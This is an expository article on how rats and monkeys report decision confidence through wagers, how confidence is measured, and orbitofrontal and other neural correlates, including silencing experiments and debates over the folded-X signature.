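# Neural dissociations of confidence from decision in rats and monkeys

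## Decisions, confidence and what a dissociation is

Decision confidence is the estimated probability that a choice just made is correct, given the evidence available. People usually report it in words, while rats and monkeys can report it by betting that they were right. Since 2008, neuroscientists have found neurons whose firing varies with confidence. In rats these neurons lie in the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe just above the eye sockets. In monkeys they lie in the parietal cortex, the frontal cortex and the pulvinar, which is part of the thalamus. In some experiments, silencing one of these areas impaired the animals' bets but left their decisions as accurate as before. Researchers call this result a dissociation. It interests them partly because it bears on how the brain is organized, and partly because it might help distinguish a creature that is merely uncertain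 from one that registers its own uncertainty.

### The decision and the confidence in it

Suppose a woman at a bus stop has left her glasses at home. She reads the number of an approaching bus as 38, though it could be 33. Her reading is a first-order decision, a choice about the world. Her decision confidence is how likely she thinks it is that she read the number correctly. If she is fairly sure, she gets up and finds her ticket, and if she isn't, she stays on the bench until the bus is closer. A confidence report is any behaviour that varies with decision confidence, such as her getting up. The definition doesn't require the report to be verbal or conscious.

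Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014) describe a laboratory version in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*. Rats sniffed a mixture of two odours and then chose a port on the left or right. The dominant odour determined which port was correct, so the choice was easy with an 80:20 mixture and hard with a 56:44 mixture. A correct choice earned a drop of water after an unpredictable delay, but a wrong one earned nothing, and the rat received no signal that it was wrong. The first-order decision is the choice of left or right. The confidence report is how long the rat keeps its snout in the port, since a long wait is worthwhile only if the rat is probably right.

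The same paper gives decision confidence an exact form. The rat's senses turn the odour into a noisy internal reading, *m′*, of the percentage of odour A in the mixture. The rat chooses the A side if *m′* lies above a boundary *b* of 50%, and the B side if it lies below. The probability that this choice is correct is

C = ½ [1 + erf( |*m′* − *b*| / (σ√2) )]

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and erf is the error function, which here converts a distance measured in units of noise into a probability. A reading right on the boundary gives 0.5, and C climbs towards 1 as the reading moves away from it.

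Suppose σ is 10 percentage points and the odour is 56% A. One sniff might produce a reading of 60, which sends the rat to the correct side with a confidence of 0.84. Another might produce 52, which also sends it to the correct side, but with a confidence of only 0.58. A third might produce 45, which sends it to the wrong side with a confidence of 0.69. The rat can therefore be more confident in a particular error than in a particular correct choice, although over many trials the readings that lead to errors cluster near the boundary, so confidence is lower on average for errors. The odour was the same all three times, so if a rat's waits follow C, they must depend on the internal reading on each trial and not just on the difficulty of the stimulus.

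Animal studies mostly use "confidence" in the narrow, probabilistic sense, while human studies often use it more broadly, for a feeling of sureness that temperament can also affect.

### Scoring the reports

Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence reports separate correct decisions from wrong ones. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, distinguish it from metacognitive bias, which is the overall level of confidence regardless of whether the decisions are correct. A person can have low confidence in every answer and still show metacognitive sensitivity by being less confident in the wrong ones.

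The usual measure of sensitivity is the type-2 AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. "Type 2" means that it scores judgements about one's own answers, whereas a type-1 score concerns answers about the world. The type-2 AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct trial carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen error. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

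Five trials are enough to compute a type-2 AUROC. Suppose a rat chooses correctly on three trials, waiting 6, 5 and 3 seconds, and wrongly on two, waiting 4 and 2 seconds. Pairing every correct trial with every error gives six pairs. The correct trial has the longer wait in every pair except 3 against 4, so the type-2 AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. If the same five waits were instead 6, 4 and 2 seconds on correct trials and 5 and 3 seconds on errors, the correct trial would have the longer wait in only three of the six pairs, and the AUROC would be 0.5.

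| | Waits after correct choices | Waits after errors | Accuracy | Mean wait | Type-2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 6, 5, 3 s | 4, 2 s | 60% | 4 s | 0.83 |
| Same waits, reassigned | 6, 4, 2 s | 5, 3 s | 60% | 4 s | 0.50 |

The rat in the second row is as accurate and as patient as the rat in the first, but its waits no longer indicate whether it was right. Researchers look for this pattern in the inactivation studies, and Lak and colleagues reported a version of it in four rats. After they silenced the orbitofrontal cortex, accuracy and average waiting time held steady while an index based on the type-2 AUROC fell. The steady average matters because a drug could shorten waits for reasons unrelated to confidence, such as making the animal restless or less keen on water.

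To draw the curve that gives the measure its name, one slides a cutoff along the waits and, at each cutoff, plots the share of correct trials with waits at least that long (the type-2 hit rate) against the same share for errors (the type-2 false alarm rate). In the first set of trials, a cutoff of 5 seconds includes two of the three correct trials and neither error, while a cutoff of 4 seconds includes one of the two errors. The area under the curve is again 5/6. The measure is free of bias in the sense that it depends only on the order of the waits, so taking a second off every wait would lower the mean to 3 seconds but leave the type-2 AUROC unchanged.

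The type-2 AUROC still depends on first-order accuracy, though. Fleming and Lau give the extreme case of someone who answers entirely at chance. Half the answers are right, but only by luck, and nothing in the evidence distinguishes them from the wrong ones, so metacognitive sensitivity should be zero too. Smaller changes in accuracy also affect the type-2 AUROC. An experimenter who finds that a drug has lowered it therefore needs to show that decisions stayed as accurate as before, since a drop in accuracy could have lowered it on its own.

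Pooling easy and hard trials can also make waiting time look like a better measure of confidence than it is. An animal that had only learned to wait longer after easy odours would score well, because easy trials are more often correct. Lak and colleagues largely avoided this problem by computing their index separately at each level of difficulty.

A second measure is the ratio meta-d′/d′. Here d′ is a signal-to-noise measure of how well the chooser tells the two stimuli apart, and meta-d′ is the d′ at which an ideal judge of its own decisions would produce the observed confidence reports. The ratio adjusts for differences in accuracy. A value of 1 is ideal, and 0.7 means that 30% of the evidence available to the decision is lost before the confidence report.

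### Dissociations, and the tools for finding them

In a single dissociation, an intervention impairs one ability and spares another. The standard objection to inferring separate machinery from this result is that the impaired ability may just be more delicate. For example, a slightly groggy rat might still make well-practised odour choices but adjust its waits less finely, even if it had no separate machinery for confidence. A double dissociation needs two interventions, each of which impairs the ability that the other spares. It answers the objection because a difference in delicacy could explain only one of the two results.

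A double dissociation is hard to demonstrate for confidence. The second intervention would have to impair decisions while leaving metacognitive sensitivity intact, but sensitivity, at least as measured by the type-2 AUROC, tends to fall with accuracy. An experimenter therefore can't simply impair the decisions and check whether the bets are unaffected. Sensitivity and accuracy can still separate in principle. Fleming and Daw, in *Self-evaluation of decision-making*, point out that if the decision and the confidence draw on partly independent evidence, a chooser performing near chance may still recognise some of its errors, a pattern called blind insight.

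Evidence that confidence and accuracy can separate also comes from humans. Fleming and Daw describe patients with damage to the front of the prefrontal cortex whose type-2 AUROC on a perceptual task was reduced but whose performance was not. They also cite blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex discriminate stimuli well above chance and have little idea which of their answers were right.

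The experiments use five main tools.

- Single-neuron recording: a fine electrode picks up the electrical spikes of one cell while the animal works. It can show that firing rises and falls with confidence, but not that the behaviour depends on that firing.
- Electrical microstimulation: a weak current passes through an electrode and excites the cells around its tip. If behaviour shifts as a result, activity in those cells can influence it.
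- Muscimol: this drug activates GABA-A receptors, through which the brain's chief inhibitory transmitter acts, and so silences neurons around the site of injection. The effect wears off, which lets experimenters compare the same animal with and without it; temporary silencing of this kind is called inactivation.
- Surgical lesion: the surgeon destroys an area permanently. The rest of the brain then has time to compensate, which can hide what the area used to do.
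- Transcranial magnetic stimulation: a coil held against the head delivers magnetic pulses that induce currents in the cortex beneath. It requires no surgery, so researchers can use it on people as well as on monkeys.

### Two pictures of where confidence comes from

Lak and colleagues begin from a disagreement about how a brain would produce confidence. On one view, one circuit settles on a choice and a second circuit uses the first's activity to estimate whether the choice is right. Li and Wang (2021) simulated an arrangement like this in *Adaptive neurons compute confidence in a decision network*. In their model, the activity of decision neurons ramps up as a choice forms, and a separate group of "confidence neurons" detects how steep the ramp is. The simulated confidence neurons reproduced typical features of confidence in humans and animals.

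On the other view, a single circuit produces both choice and confidence. If neurons represent evidence as probabilities, as Bayesian theories of the brain propose, then the neural activity that determines the choice already contains the degree of certainty. In the odour formula above, for example, the side of the boundary on which the reading falls gives the choice, and its distance from the boundary gives the confidence. Recordings from monkeys fit this view, since parietal neurons that represent a decision also encode the confidence in it. In *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence*, Khalvati, Kiani and Rao (2021) found that a single Bayesian model accounted for monkeys' accuracy and predicted their confidence when the animals judged the direction of a moving stimulus and then wagered on their judgement. A mathematical model can't establish how many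 circuits are involved, but this one suggests that the wagers alone don't require a second circuit.

Fleming and Daw express the contrast mathematically, as a matter of degree. Each trial has a decision variable, which determines the choice, and a confidence variable. In their second-order model, these are two correlated, noisy samples of evidence, and the chooser estimates its chance of being right from the confidence variable and its choice, much as it might judge somebody else's answer. Their first-order model is the special case in which the two variables are the same.

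A chooser that uses a single variable for both choice and confidence always picks the side that variable favours, so with two equally likely options its confidence can never drop below 0.5. With separate variables, confidence can drop below 0.5, which means the chooser judges that it has probably just made a mistake. People often do this, sometimes within moments of pressing the wrong button. This isn't decisive evidence for two circuits, because a single circuit that kept collecting evidence after the choice could also come to favour the other option.

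The two pictures seem to make opposite predictions about silencing experiments. If a second circuit computes confidence, silencing it should impair the bets and spare the decisions, whereas silencing a shared circuit should impair both. But Lak and colleagues think it likely that regions involved in the perceptual decision compute choice and confidence together and then relay the confidence to the orbitofrontal cortex. Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex would then impair the bets even though confidence had been computed as usual elsewhere. A dissociation of bets from decisions therefore shows that the bets need something the decisions don't, but it takes further evidence to show that they need the computation of confidence.

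### Why the question reached theories of consciousness

According to higher-order theory, an otherwise unconscious mental state becomes conscious through a higher-order perception of it or thought about it (Carruthers and Gennaro 2026, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Seeing a bus is a first-order state, because it represents something in the world. A higher-order state represents another of one's own mental states, such as seeing the bus. On this view, a person could see the bus and even step out of its way without the seeing being conscious, if she did not suitably represent herself as seeing it. Rival first-order theories try to explain conscious experience through states directed at the world, without higher-order representations.

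Decision confidence looks like a candidate for a higher-order state, since it concerns the chooser's own decision. In *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024) follow the psychologist Josef Perner in arguing that an animal's behaviour hardly distinguishes being in a state from knowing that it is in that state. A monkey that declines a hard test may be acting on uncertainty without being aware of it. Separability seemed to offer a way to tell the two apart, because an intervention that disrupts an animal's judgement about a perception or memory, but spares the perception or memory itself, suggests that the judgement was something additional. Subias and colleagues read experiments on monkeys with impaired prefrontal function this way and take the results as support for procedural metacognition, which works through feelings of certainty or doubt and needs no concept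 of a mind.

That still falls short of the state that higher-order theory requires. In *A computational framework for the study of confidence in humans and animals*, Kepecs and Mainen (2012) accept that confidence may count as higher order, but argue that simple neural computations available to many species can generate it. It also matters whether the confidence is about the answer or about having seen the stimulus. In the human experiment reported in *Visibility Is Not Equivalent to Confidence*, participants could know that they had answered correctly without knowing that they had seen the stimulus.

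## How rats and monkeys can report confidence with a bet

Researchers can learn something about an animal's confidence from its bets without recording from its brain. How much they learn depends on when the animal bets.

### Three points at which an animal can bet

In the classic opt-out task, the bet comes before the decision. The animal sees a discrimination or memory problem and can either attempt it for a large reward or decline it for a small guaranteed one. Monkeys and a few other species typically attempt the easy problems and decline the hard ones, according to *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, but they need many hundreds of trials to start using the option strategically. Over that many trials, they could learn a simpler rule than declining when unsure. For example, an animal may decline stimuli in the middle of the range because they have often gone unrewarded,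 regardless of how uncertain it is on a given trial.

Khalvati and colleagues modelled the behaviour of monkeys that watched a patch of moving dots, some of which drifted together to the left or right. After a delay, the monkey reported the direction by looking at a left or right target. A correct report brought a large drop of juice, and a wrong one brought no juice and a short timeout. On a random half of trials, a third "sure target" appeared midway through the delay, after the monkey had seen the dots, and looking at it always earned a small drop.

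The monkey can't tell until the middle of the delay whether the sure target will appear, so it has to decide about the dots on every trial. The same reasoning underlies the version of the task in *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks*, which used an artificial network instead of a monkey and in which the sure target gave 0.7 times the reward for a correct choice. To maximise its reward, the network should choose the sure target whenever its confidence is below 0.7.

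In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, two monkeys took the sure target most often when the motion was weak or brief. They were also more accurate when they declined the sure target than when it was not offered. To see why this comparison is useful, suppose a monkey decides correctly on 70% of trials with a certain weak motion when there is no sure target. If it takes the sure target on 40% of these trials when it is offered, and would have been right on only 55% of those, its accuracy on the remaining 60% rises to 80%. A monkey that went by the strength of the motion alone would stay at 70%, since the motion is equally strong on all of these trials.

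When the monkey takes the sure target, however, it never shows which direction it had settled on. Researchers often call this task post-decision wagering, but in the stricter sense of the term, the animal first makes a choice that the experimenter can see and then bets something on having been right. The task used by Lak and colleagues, in which the rat bets its time, fits this stricter sense.

| | Opt-out | Sure target | Wager after the choice |
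|---|---|---|---|
| When the animal bets | Before attempting the problem | After the evidence, before showing a choice | After showing a choice |
| What the experimenter sees on each trial | A choice or a refusal | A choice or the sure target | A choice and a bet |
| Is accuracy known when the animal bets low? | No | No | Yes |

### Why it helps to see the choice and the bet together

Lak and colleagues object to opt-out tasks because an animal may decline a decision when its attention or motivation lapses. A drowsy monkey that misses the dots and takes the sure target may have noticed that it is drowsy without judging a particular decision. Its higher accuracy on the other trials doesn't count against this explanation, because opting out when drowsy would also raise accuracy on the trials that remain.

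*Focal optogenetic suppression* argues instead that the monkeys' behaviour and earlier quantitative analyses support treating the sure-target choice as a prediction of accuracy rather than a sign of lapses. The bets alone can't easily settle the question, because the trials that would help most are those on which the monkey took the sure target, and those trials have no decision to score.

If the animal chooses and bets on the same trial, the experimenter can measure how accurate its decisions are when it bets low. If lapses of attention were the only reason for betting low, accuracy on low-bet trials should be close to chance even when the stimulus is easy, and bet size should be unrelated to accuracy on attentive trials.

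A bet that can take many sizes is also easier to interpret than one with only two. With just a high and a low bet, the experimenter has to find payoffs that make both worth using, and those payoffs depend on how much each animal minds losing. An animal that strongly dislikes losing might always bet low, even if it can tell its good decisions from its bad ones. Waiting time largely avoids this problem because the animal can wait slightly more or less.

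### How long a rat should wait

In the time wager, Lak and colleagues drew the delay before each reward from an exponential distribution with a time constant τ of 1.5 seconds, a minimum of 0.5 seconds and a maximum of 8 seconds. On correct trials, the water normally ends the wait, so the experimenter can't see how long the rat would have stayed. To measure this, the researchers withheld the water on 10 to 15% of correct trials, called catch trials. Error trials are never rewarded, so the rat's full wait can be measured without catch trials.

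Suppose the rat arrives at the port with confidence C. If it chose correctly, the exponential delay makes the water arrive at a steady expected rate of 1/τ, or about 0.67 drops per second, for as long as it hasn't yet come. If it chose wrongly, the rate is zero. The rat doesn't know which of these situations it is in, but each second without water is evidence that it was wrong. The probability of having had no water by time *t* is e^(−*t*/τ) after a correct choice and 1 after an error, so Bayes' rule gives

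P(correct | no water by *t*) = C e^(−*t*/τ) / (1 − C + C e^(−*t*/τ))

Multiplying this probability by 1/τ gives the expected reward rate, *r*(*t*). With C at 0.75, the probability that the rat was right falls from 0.75 at the start to 0.52 after 1.5 seconds and 0.29 after 3 seconds, so the expected rate falls from 0.50 to 0.35 to 0.19 drops per second.

Meanwhile the rat could be starting a new trial. The opportunity cost of waiting, *k*, is the average rate at which the rat earns water over the session. The rat should stay while *r*(*t*) is above *k* and leave when it drops to *k*. Setting the two equal and solving for *t* gives the best waiting time:

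WT = τ ln[ C/(1 − C) × (1 − *k*τ)/(*k*τ) ]

If τ = 1.5 seconds and *k*τ = 0.2, or one drop of water every 7.5 seconds on average, the second fraction is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

| Confidence C | Odds of being correct, C/(1 − C) | Odds × 4 | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.5 | 6 | 2.7 s |
| 0.75 | 3 | 12 | 3.7 s |
| 0.90 | 9 | 36 | 5.4 s |

In each case the rat should leave when the probability that it was right has fallen to 0.2. A rat that starts more confident takes longer to reach that point, and each doubling of the starting odds that it was right adds about one second to the wait. A rise in *k*, perhaps because water has become easier to get elsewhere, shortens all three waits by the same amount.

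The formula simplifies the task by omitting the half-second minimum and the 8-second maximum. A rat that knew about the maximum would have no reason to wait beyond it. The formula also gives an infinite wait to a rat that is certain it chose correctly. Lak and colleagues point out that this can't happen in practice, because the catch trials prevent the rat from ever being certain of its water.

### Three predictions, and what ten rats did

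Ten rats learned the task over six to eight weeks and then averaged more than 400 trials a session. The two odours were mirror-image forms of the same chemical, and the mixtures ranged from 80:20 through 60:40 and 56:44 to 50:50, presented in random order. Lak and colleagues estimated the noise in the rats' readings, σ, from how often they chose correctly, and got about 18 percentage points. They then adjusted *k* until the model's overall distribution of waits matched the rat's. To fit the full distribution, they also blurred the model's waits to allow for a rat's imperfect sense of time. None of these steps used the relation between how long a rat waited and whether it was right, so the model could have failed to predict that relation.

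It predicted that accuracy would increase with waiting time. Across the rats, accuracy rose from chance after the shortest waits to nearly perfect after the longest.

A rat's psychometric curve plots its choices against the odour mixture, and a steep curve means the rat discriminates well. The model predicted a steeper curve on trials with long waits. This is a more demanding test than the first, because decisions must be better on long-wait trials even when the mixture is the same. In all ten rats, the curve was steeper for the longest 30% of waits than for the rest.

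The remaining prediction was that waits would lengthen with ease on correct trials and shorten with ease on errors. On a graph the two lines fan out from a common point, and researchers call the shape a folded X. The shortening on errors looks odd at first, since easy odours ought to make a rat more confident. But to get an 80:20 mixture wrong, the rat needs enough noise to push its reading from 80 to below the boundary at 50, and such a reading will rarely land far below it. A 56:44 mixture needs only a small push, so more of the mistaken readings end up well past the boundary. With σ at 18, the odour model gives these averages:

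| Mixture | Expected accuracy | Average distance from boundary, correct trials | Average distance from boundary, errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 50% | 14 points | 14 points |
| 56:44 | 63% | 17 points | 12 points |
| 60:40 | 71% | 19 points | 11 points |
| 80:20 | 95% | 32 points | 7 points |

Confidence rises with this distance, and the rats' average waits diverged in the same way.

Lapses of attention could explain part of the pattern. If a rat guesses and leaves early whenever it isn't paying attention, that alone would make its waits after errors shorter for easy odours, where most errors are lapses, than for hard ones, where it makes most errors while paying attention. But lapses wouldn't explain why the longest waits followed decisions that were nearly always right. If the rat distinguished only attentive trials from inattentive ones, its longest waits would include plenty of attentive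 decisions about 56:44 mixtures, many of them wrong.

How long the rats waited also depended on things other than confidence. Seven of the ten rats waited longer after a correct trial, and five waited longer after a trial with a long wait, although neither effect was significant across the group. These effects lengthened or shortened the waits without significantly changing how they varied with the difficulty and outcome of the current trial.

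The time wager also works with monkeys. In *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection*, monkeys made a perceptual or memory decision by touching a picture, then kept pressing it for as long as they were willing to wait. The required waits ranged from 5.25 to 11.25 seconds, and about 20% of correct trials were catch trials.

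### Whether the pattern identifies confidence

Hangya, Sanders and Kepecs, in *A mathematical framework for statistical decision confidence*, prove that the signatures follow from the definition of confidence as a probability, with few assumptions about the noise. They also derive another signature, that average confidence is exactly 0.75 when the stimulus favours neither option. If the signatures were unique to confidence, a researcher could treat any waiting time, pupil response or neural activity that showed them as a measure of confidence.

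Hangya and colleagues state that the proof about errors holds only if the chooser has no separate information about how hard each trial is. If all the impossible trials come in one block, the chooser can learn that it is guessing, and its confidence in that block drops to 0.5. Confidence can't go lower than that in their framework, so it can't fall on errors as the trials get easier. Lak and colleagues mixed the difficulties at random, which is meant to prevent this.

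Random order may not be enough, though. Rausch and Zehetleitner (2019), in *The folded X-pattern is not necessarily a statistical signature of decision confidence*, give the example of a driver trying to make out a traffic light in heavy rain, who can see that the rain is obscuring the view. They simulated ideal choosers that had a separate cue to the difficulty of each trial. When the cue was reliable, confidence was higher on easier trials, for errors as well as correct choices. The folded X returned only when the cue was very noisy. Using a reliable cue also made confidence a better predictor of accuracy, so a chooser can compute its confidence correctly without showing the folded X. Rausch and Zehetleitner also discuss an analysis by Adler and Ma (2018), who found that the pattern fails to appear when the stimulus is only probabilistically related to the correct answer.

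This objection applies more to moving dots than to odours. The percentage of dots that drift together sets the difficulty but not the direction, so a viewer may be able to see that the motion is weak whatever its direction. Rausch and Zehetleitner cite two studies in which people judging such dots were more confident in their errors when the motion was stronger. In the odour task, the proportion of the two odours determines both the correct side and the difficulty, so the difficulty may be hard to sense on its own. Lak and colleagues also found that time spent sniffing, another possible cue to difficulty, varied little with the mixture. Rausch and Zehetleitner accept that the rats' waits were consistent with the folded X.

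The figure of 0.75 is less robust. Rausch and Zehetleitner show that it requires difficulty to vary continuously and to include very easy trials, whereas the rats met only four levels. The confidence formula for the odour task depends on a similar assumption, because it is exact only if every possible mixture is equally likely. With σ at 18, the formula gives a confidence of 0.71 for a reading of 60. A rat that knew there were only seven equally common mixtures should have a confidence of only 0.63 for the same reading. The readings would still rank in the same order of confidence, and the three predictions about waiting depend mainly on that order.

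Another problem is that the signatures can appear without Bayesian confidence. A rat that made its wait proportional to the distance between its reading and the boundary would satisfy all three predictions without working out a probability. In the human experiment reported in *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation*, average confidence rose from 3.39 to 3.66 on correct trials as the task became easier, and fell from 2.74 to 2.68 on errors. All seven rules the researchers tested for turning evidence into confidence reproduced both changes. Fleming and Daw found that the folded X appears whether choice and confidence use the same variable or two different ones, so it can't be used to determine whether the brain has a separate circuit for confidence.

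Defenders of the statistical account have looked for support in people, who can report their confidence directly. Sanders, Hangya and Kepecs (2016), in *Signatures of a Statistical Computation in the Human Sense of Confidence*, found the folded X in confidence reports from perceptual and general-knowledge tasks. *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports* replies that the experiment couldn't determine whether the confidence was Bayesian. Xue (2024) compared 16 models across three human experiments. Models in which people set their confidence criteria directly on the sensory evidence did much better than those in which they first computed a probability.

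Lak and colleagues argue that only a model that includes the probability of being correct could explain how long their rats waited. This is right if it means only that the waits must carry information about that probability, because distance and probability rank the trials identically in the odour task. But the rats need not compute the probability, since the distance rule can explain the waits without it. Simpler rules can be hard to distinguish from the probability in more complicated tasks too. *A low-dimensional approximation of optimal confidence* describes a simplified rule whose output had a correlation of 0.99 with the true probability of being correct in simulations.

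For the silencing experiments, waiting only has to vary with the probability of being right while the stimulus stays the same, whichever rule the rats use. The steeper curve on long waits and the gap between waits on correct trials and errors are good evidence that it does.

### What learned reward can explain

The simpler explanation that the rats had only learned to wait longer after easy odours, which lead to water more often, does not fit this result. A rat that had learned only this would give each mixture a single value, so it would have no reason to wait longer after getting a 56:44 mixture right than after getting it wrong.

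Learned reward can still lengthen a wait independently of confidence. In *Temporal dynamics of choice behavior in rats and humans*, rats stayed longer at a spout, and people held down a key for longer, when they had learned by experience that the option had a higher probability of reward. A rat in the odour task might likewise wait longer on the left because the left port has recently delivered more reward. This is one reason to compare waits at the same difficulty and to check the effects of earlier trials.

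The learning explanation is much harder to exclude if the rat associates reward with its own reading of the odour instead of with the odour itself. Readings near 52 have often led to nothing and readings near 80 have usually led to water, so the rat could learn to give up early after a reading near 52 and keep waiting after one near 80. Because the reading changes from sniff to sniff, the rat would then wait for different times after the same 56:44 mixture, and its waits would show all three signatures.

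Artificial networks can learn to make confidence-like bets through training of this general kind. The network in *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks* learned the sure-target task by maximising its overall reward, without labels showing when to choose the sure target. The network in *A recurrent neural network framework for flexible and adaptive decision making* learned to choose the sure target more often when the motion was weak and brief, much as monkeys do. If a rat learned how long to wait in this way, its waits would still be confidence reports, because they would vary with the probability that its choice was correct.

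## Recordings from orbitofrontal neurons in rats

If a rat's waits vary with the probability that it chose correctly, its brain must carry that information while it waits. In 2008, Adam Kepecs, Naoshige Uchida, Hatim Zariwala and Zachary Mainen reported in *Nature* that single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex carry it. Costa's doctoral thesis, *Neural and behavioral correlates of decision confidence* (2014), which Mainen supervised, calls this the first evidence of neural correlates of decision confidence in animals.

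### The task and the neurons

The rats performed an earlier version of the odour task, without the long waits. At a central port, they sniffed the mixtures before going left or right. The mixtures ranged from pure odours to close blends such as 56:44. Only correct choices earned a reward, so a rat that doubted its choice also had reason not to expect a reward. The researchers delayed the reward by 0.3 to 2 seconds. During the delay, the rat stayed in the port it had chosen, with no signal of whether it was right.

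As the mixture became easier, 24% of the recorded neurons fired less during this delay after correct choices and more after errors. This pattern is an upside-down version of the folded X formed by the rats' waits. Another 19% of the neurons showed the opposite pattern. The researchers called the larger group uncertainty neurons and the smaller group confidence neurons, although both carry the same information with opposite signs.

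The more an uncertainty neuron fired, the less likely the rat was to have chosen correctly, and at the highest firing rates the rat's accuracy was about chance. The neurons therefore seem to have signalled that a choice was close to a guess rather than that it was definitely wrong. If they had signalled definite mistakes, accuracy at those rates should have fallen below chance.

Mainen and Kepecs (2009) report in *Neural representation of behavioral outcomes in the orbitofrontal cortex* that one third of neurons fitted the confidence models, while the two groups in Costa's account add up to 43%. Such shares depend on the test used to classify neurons. For the population average of uncertainty neurons, the researchers selected neurons that fired more before unrewarded outcomes than before rewarded ones, at the 5% significance level. About one neuron in 20 would pass such a test by chance,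 so both figures are well above that rate.

### Confidence as a distance

The researchers needed a definition of confidence that didn't depend on the neurons, so they took one from a model of the decision. The model is much like the one behind the odour formula given earlier, but with a second source of noise. On each trial, it draws a noisy sample, *s*, of the odour and another, *b*, of the remembered boundary between the two categories. The choice depends on whether *s* is above or below *b*, and confidence is the distance between them, |*s* − *b*|.

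Suppose the rat smells a 56:44 mixture three times.

| | Odour sample *s* | Boundary sample *b* | Choice | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sniff | 63 | 49 | Correct | 14 |
| Second sniff | 57 | 54 | Correct | 3 |
| Third sniff | 52 | 57 | Wrong | 5 |

The rat's choice and its confidence both come from the difference between the odour sample and the boundary sample. If the odour sample has a standard deviation of 12 points and the boundary sample one of 9, and the two vary independently, their difference has a standard deviation of √(12² + 9²) = 15. A rat with this noise makes the same choices as one that remembers the boundary perfectly but has 15 points of noise in its odour sample.

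The two rats differ in what a neuron would need to receive to track confidence. Costa gives two reasons to think much of the noise arises after the smell has reached the brain. In the piriform cortex, which receives signals from the olfactory bulb, a small sample of neurons carried more than enough information in a single sniff to account for the rats' accuracy. Rats also don't become more accurate by sniffing for longer, as they should if the smell were hard to make out. If part of the noise is in the remembered boundary, a neuron that responded only to the smell, or even to the rat's noisy reading of it, would track confidence imperfectly, because it would also need the boundary the rat was using on that trial.

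A race model predicted the same firing pattern, so the pattern fits more than one account of how the brain reaches the decision. In a race model, evidence for each option builds up separately, and the first total to reach a threshold determines the choice. A narrow win can therefore serve as a sign of low confidence.

### Why the odour can't explain the firing

On trials with the same mixture, a neuron that responds only to the odour should fire at the same average rate whether the rat chooses correctly or not. If a neuron fires at 9 spikes per second on error trials and 6 on correct trials, before the rat has had any feedback, the difference must come from something inside the rat.

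A difference in firing between correct and wrong trials need not reflect confidence. A rat that gets the same mixture right on one trial and wrong on another has gone to different ports, and Costa describes earlier recordings in which orbitofrontal neurons encoded the direction of the choice and the location of the port. A neuron that preferred the left port would show this difference without carrying any information about accuracy. Comparing mirror-image mixtures distinguishes confidence from a preference for one side. In the table below, odour A is rewarded on the left.

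| What raises the neuron's firing | 56% A, correct against wrong | 44% A, correct against wrong | As mixtures become easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odour A | No difference | No difference | Rises or falls with the share of A |
| A difficult mixture | No difference | No difference | Falls after correct choices and errors alike |
| Being at the left port | Higher when correct | Higher when wrong | No change for a given port |
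| Confidence | Higher when correct | Higher when correct | Rises after correct choices, falls after errors |

The confidence neurons matched the last row, and the uncertainty neurons matched it with the signs reversed. Rats make most of their errors on difficult mixtures, so a neuron that merely fired more for difficult mixtures could have passed the researchers' test for inclusion in the average. The slope on errors distinguishes such a neuron from the uncertainty neurons, because it would fire less on easy errors than on difficult ones, while the uncertainty neurons fired more on easy errors.

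Lapses of attention are harder to rule out, as they were for the waits. Suppose a rat guesses on 10% of trials and otherwise has the accuracy given earlier, 95% for an 80:20 mixture and 63% for a 56:44 mixture. Lapses would then cause 53% of its errors on the easy mixture and 13% on the hard one. A neuron that fired whenever the rat was inattentive would therefore fire more on easy errors than on hard ones, as an uncertainty neuron does. But lapses would account for only 6% of correct choices on the easy mixture and 8% on the hard one, so the neuron's firing after correct choices would hardly vary with difficulty. The uncertainty neurons' firing did vary with difficulty after correct choices, which is better evidence against lapses than the pattern on errors.

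The researchers also checked whether the firing could reflect an expectation built up over previous trials. Past rewards, choices and outcomes did not explain it.

### Giving up on a trial

A signal that tracks confidence might not influence what the rat does. To find out whether rats use their confidence, the researchers lengthened the delay to between 2 and 8 seconds and let the rat leave the port early to start again. If it had chosen wrongly and stayed for the full 8 seconds, it heard a tone and then had to wait through a timeout. If it left, it could expect an easier mixture on the next trial. Medical Xpress' *Study shows that laboratory rats calculate confidence to make decisions* (2008) compares the rat's position to that of a driver who turned at a crossroads some minutes ago, has seen nothing since, and is wondering whether to turn back.

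The rats abandoned and restarted trials more often after errors than after correct choices, and the difference was larger for easy mixtures. The uncertainty neurons had fired in the same pattern. The researchers had shown that neurons track confidence and that rats act on it, but they didn't record neurons during this version of the task, so they couldn't tell whether a neuron's firing on a given trial predicted whether the rat would abandon it.

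Costa later recorded neurons in rats during the time wager. Soon after the choice, the firing of some orbitofrontal neurons was related to both the rat's confidence and how long it would wait. The same was true of some neurons in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the forebrain that is also involved in evaluating outcomes.

Orbitofrontal neurons that contain the protein parvalbumin, which marks a major type of local inhibitory neuron, may help end the rat's wait. In recordings described in a project summary published by the DFG, Germany's main research funding body, many of these cells became active just as the rat gave up waiting. According to the summary, this is evidence for a specialised circuit that links confidence signals to the decision to leave.

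### Smell and sound

The 2008 recordings involved only smell. The uncertainty neurons might therefore have been responding to smells that registered as ambiguous in the rat's brain, and which happened to go with mistakes. Masset, Ott and colleagues (2020), in *Behavior- and Modality-General Representation of Confidence in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, tested this by having rats make decisions about either odours or sounds and then choose how long to wait for a reward. Single neurons encoded confidence whichever sense the rat had used. A neuron that responded to ambiguous smells would not be expected to fire in the same way after a difficult sound.

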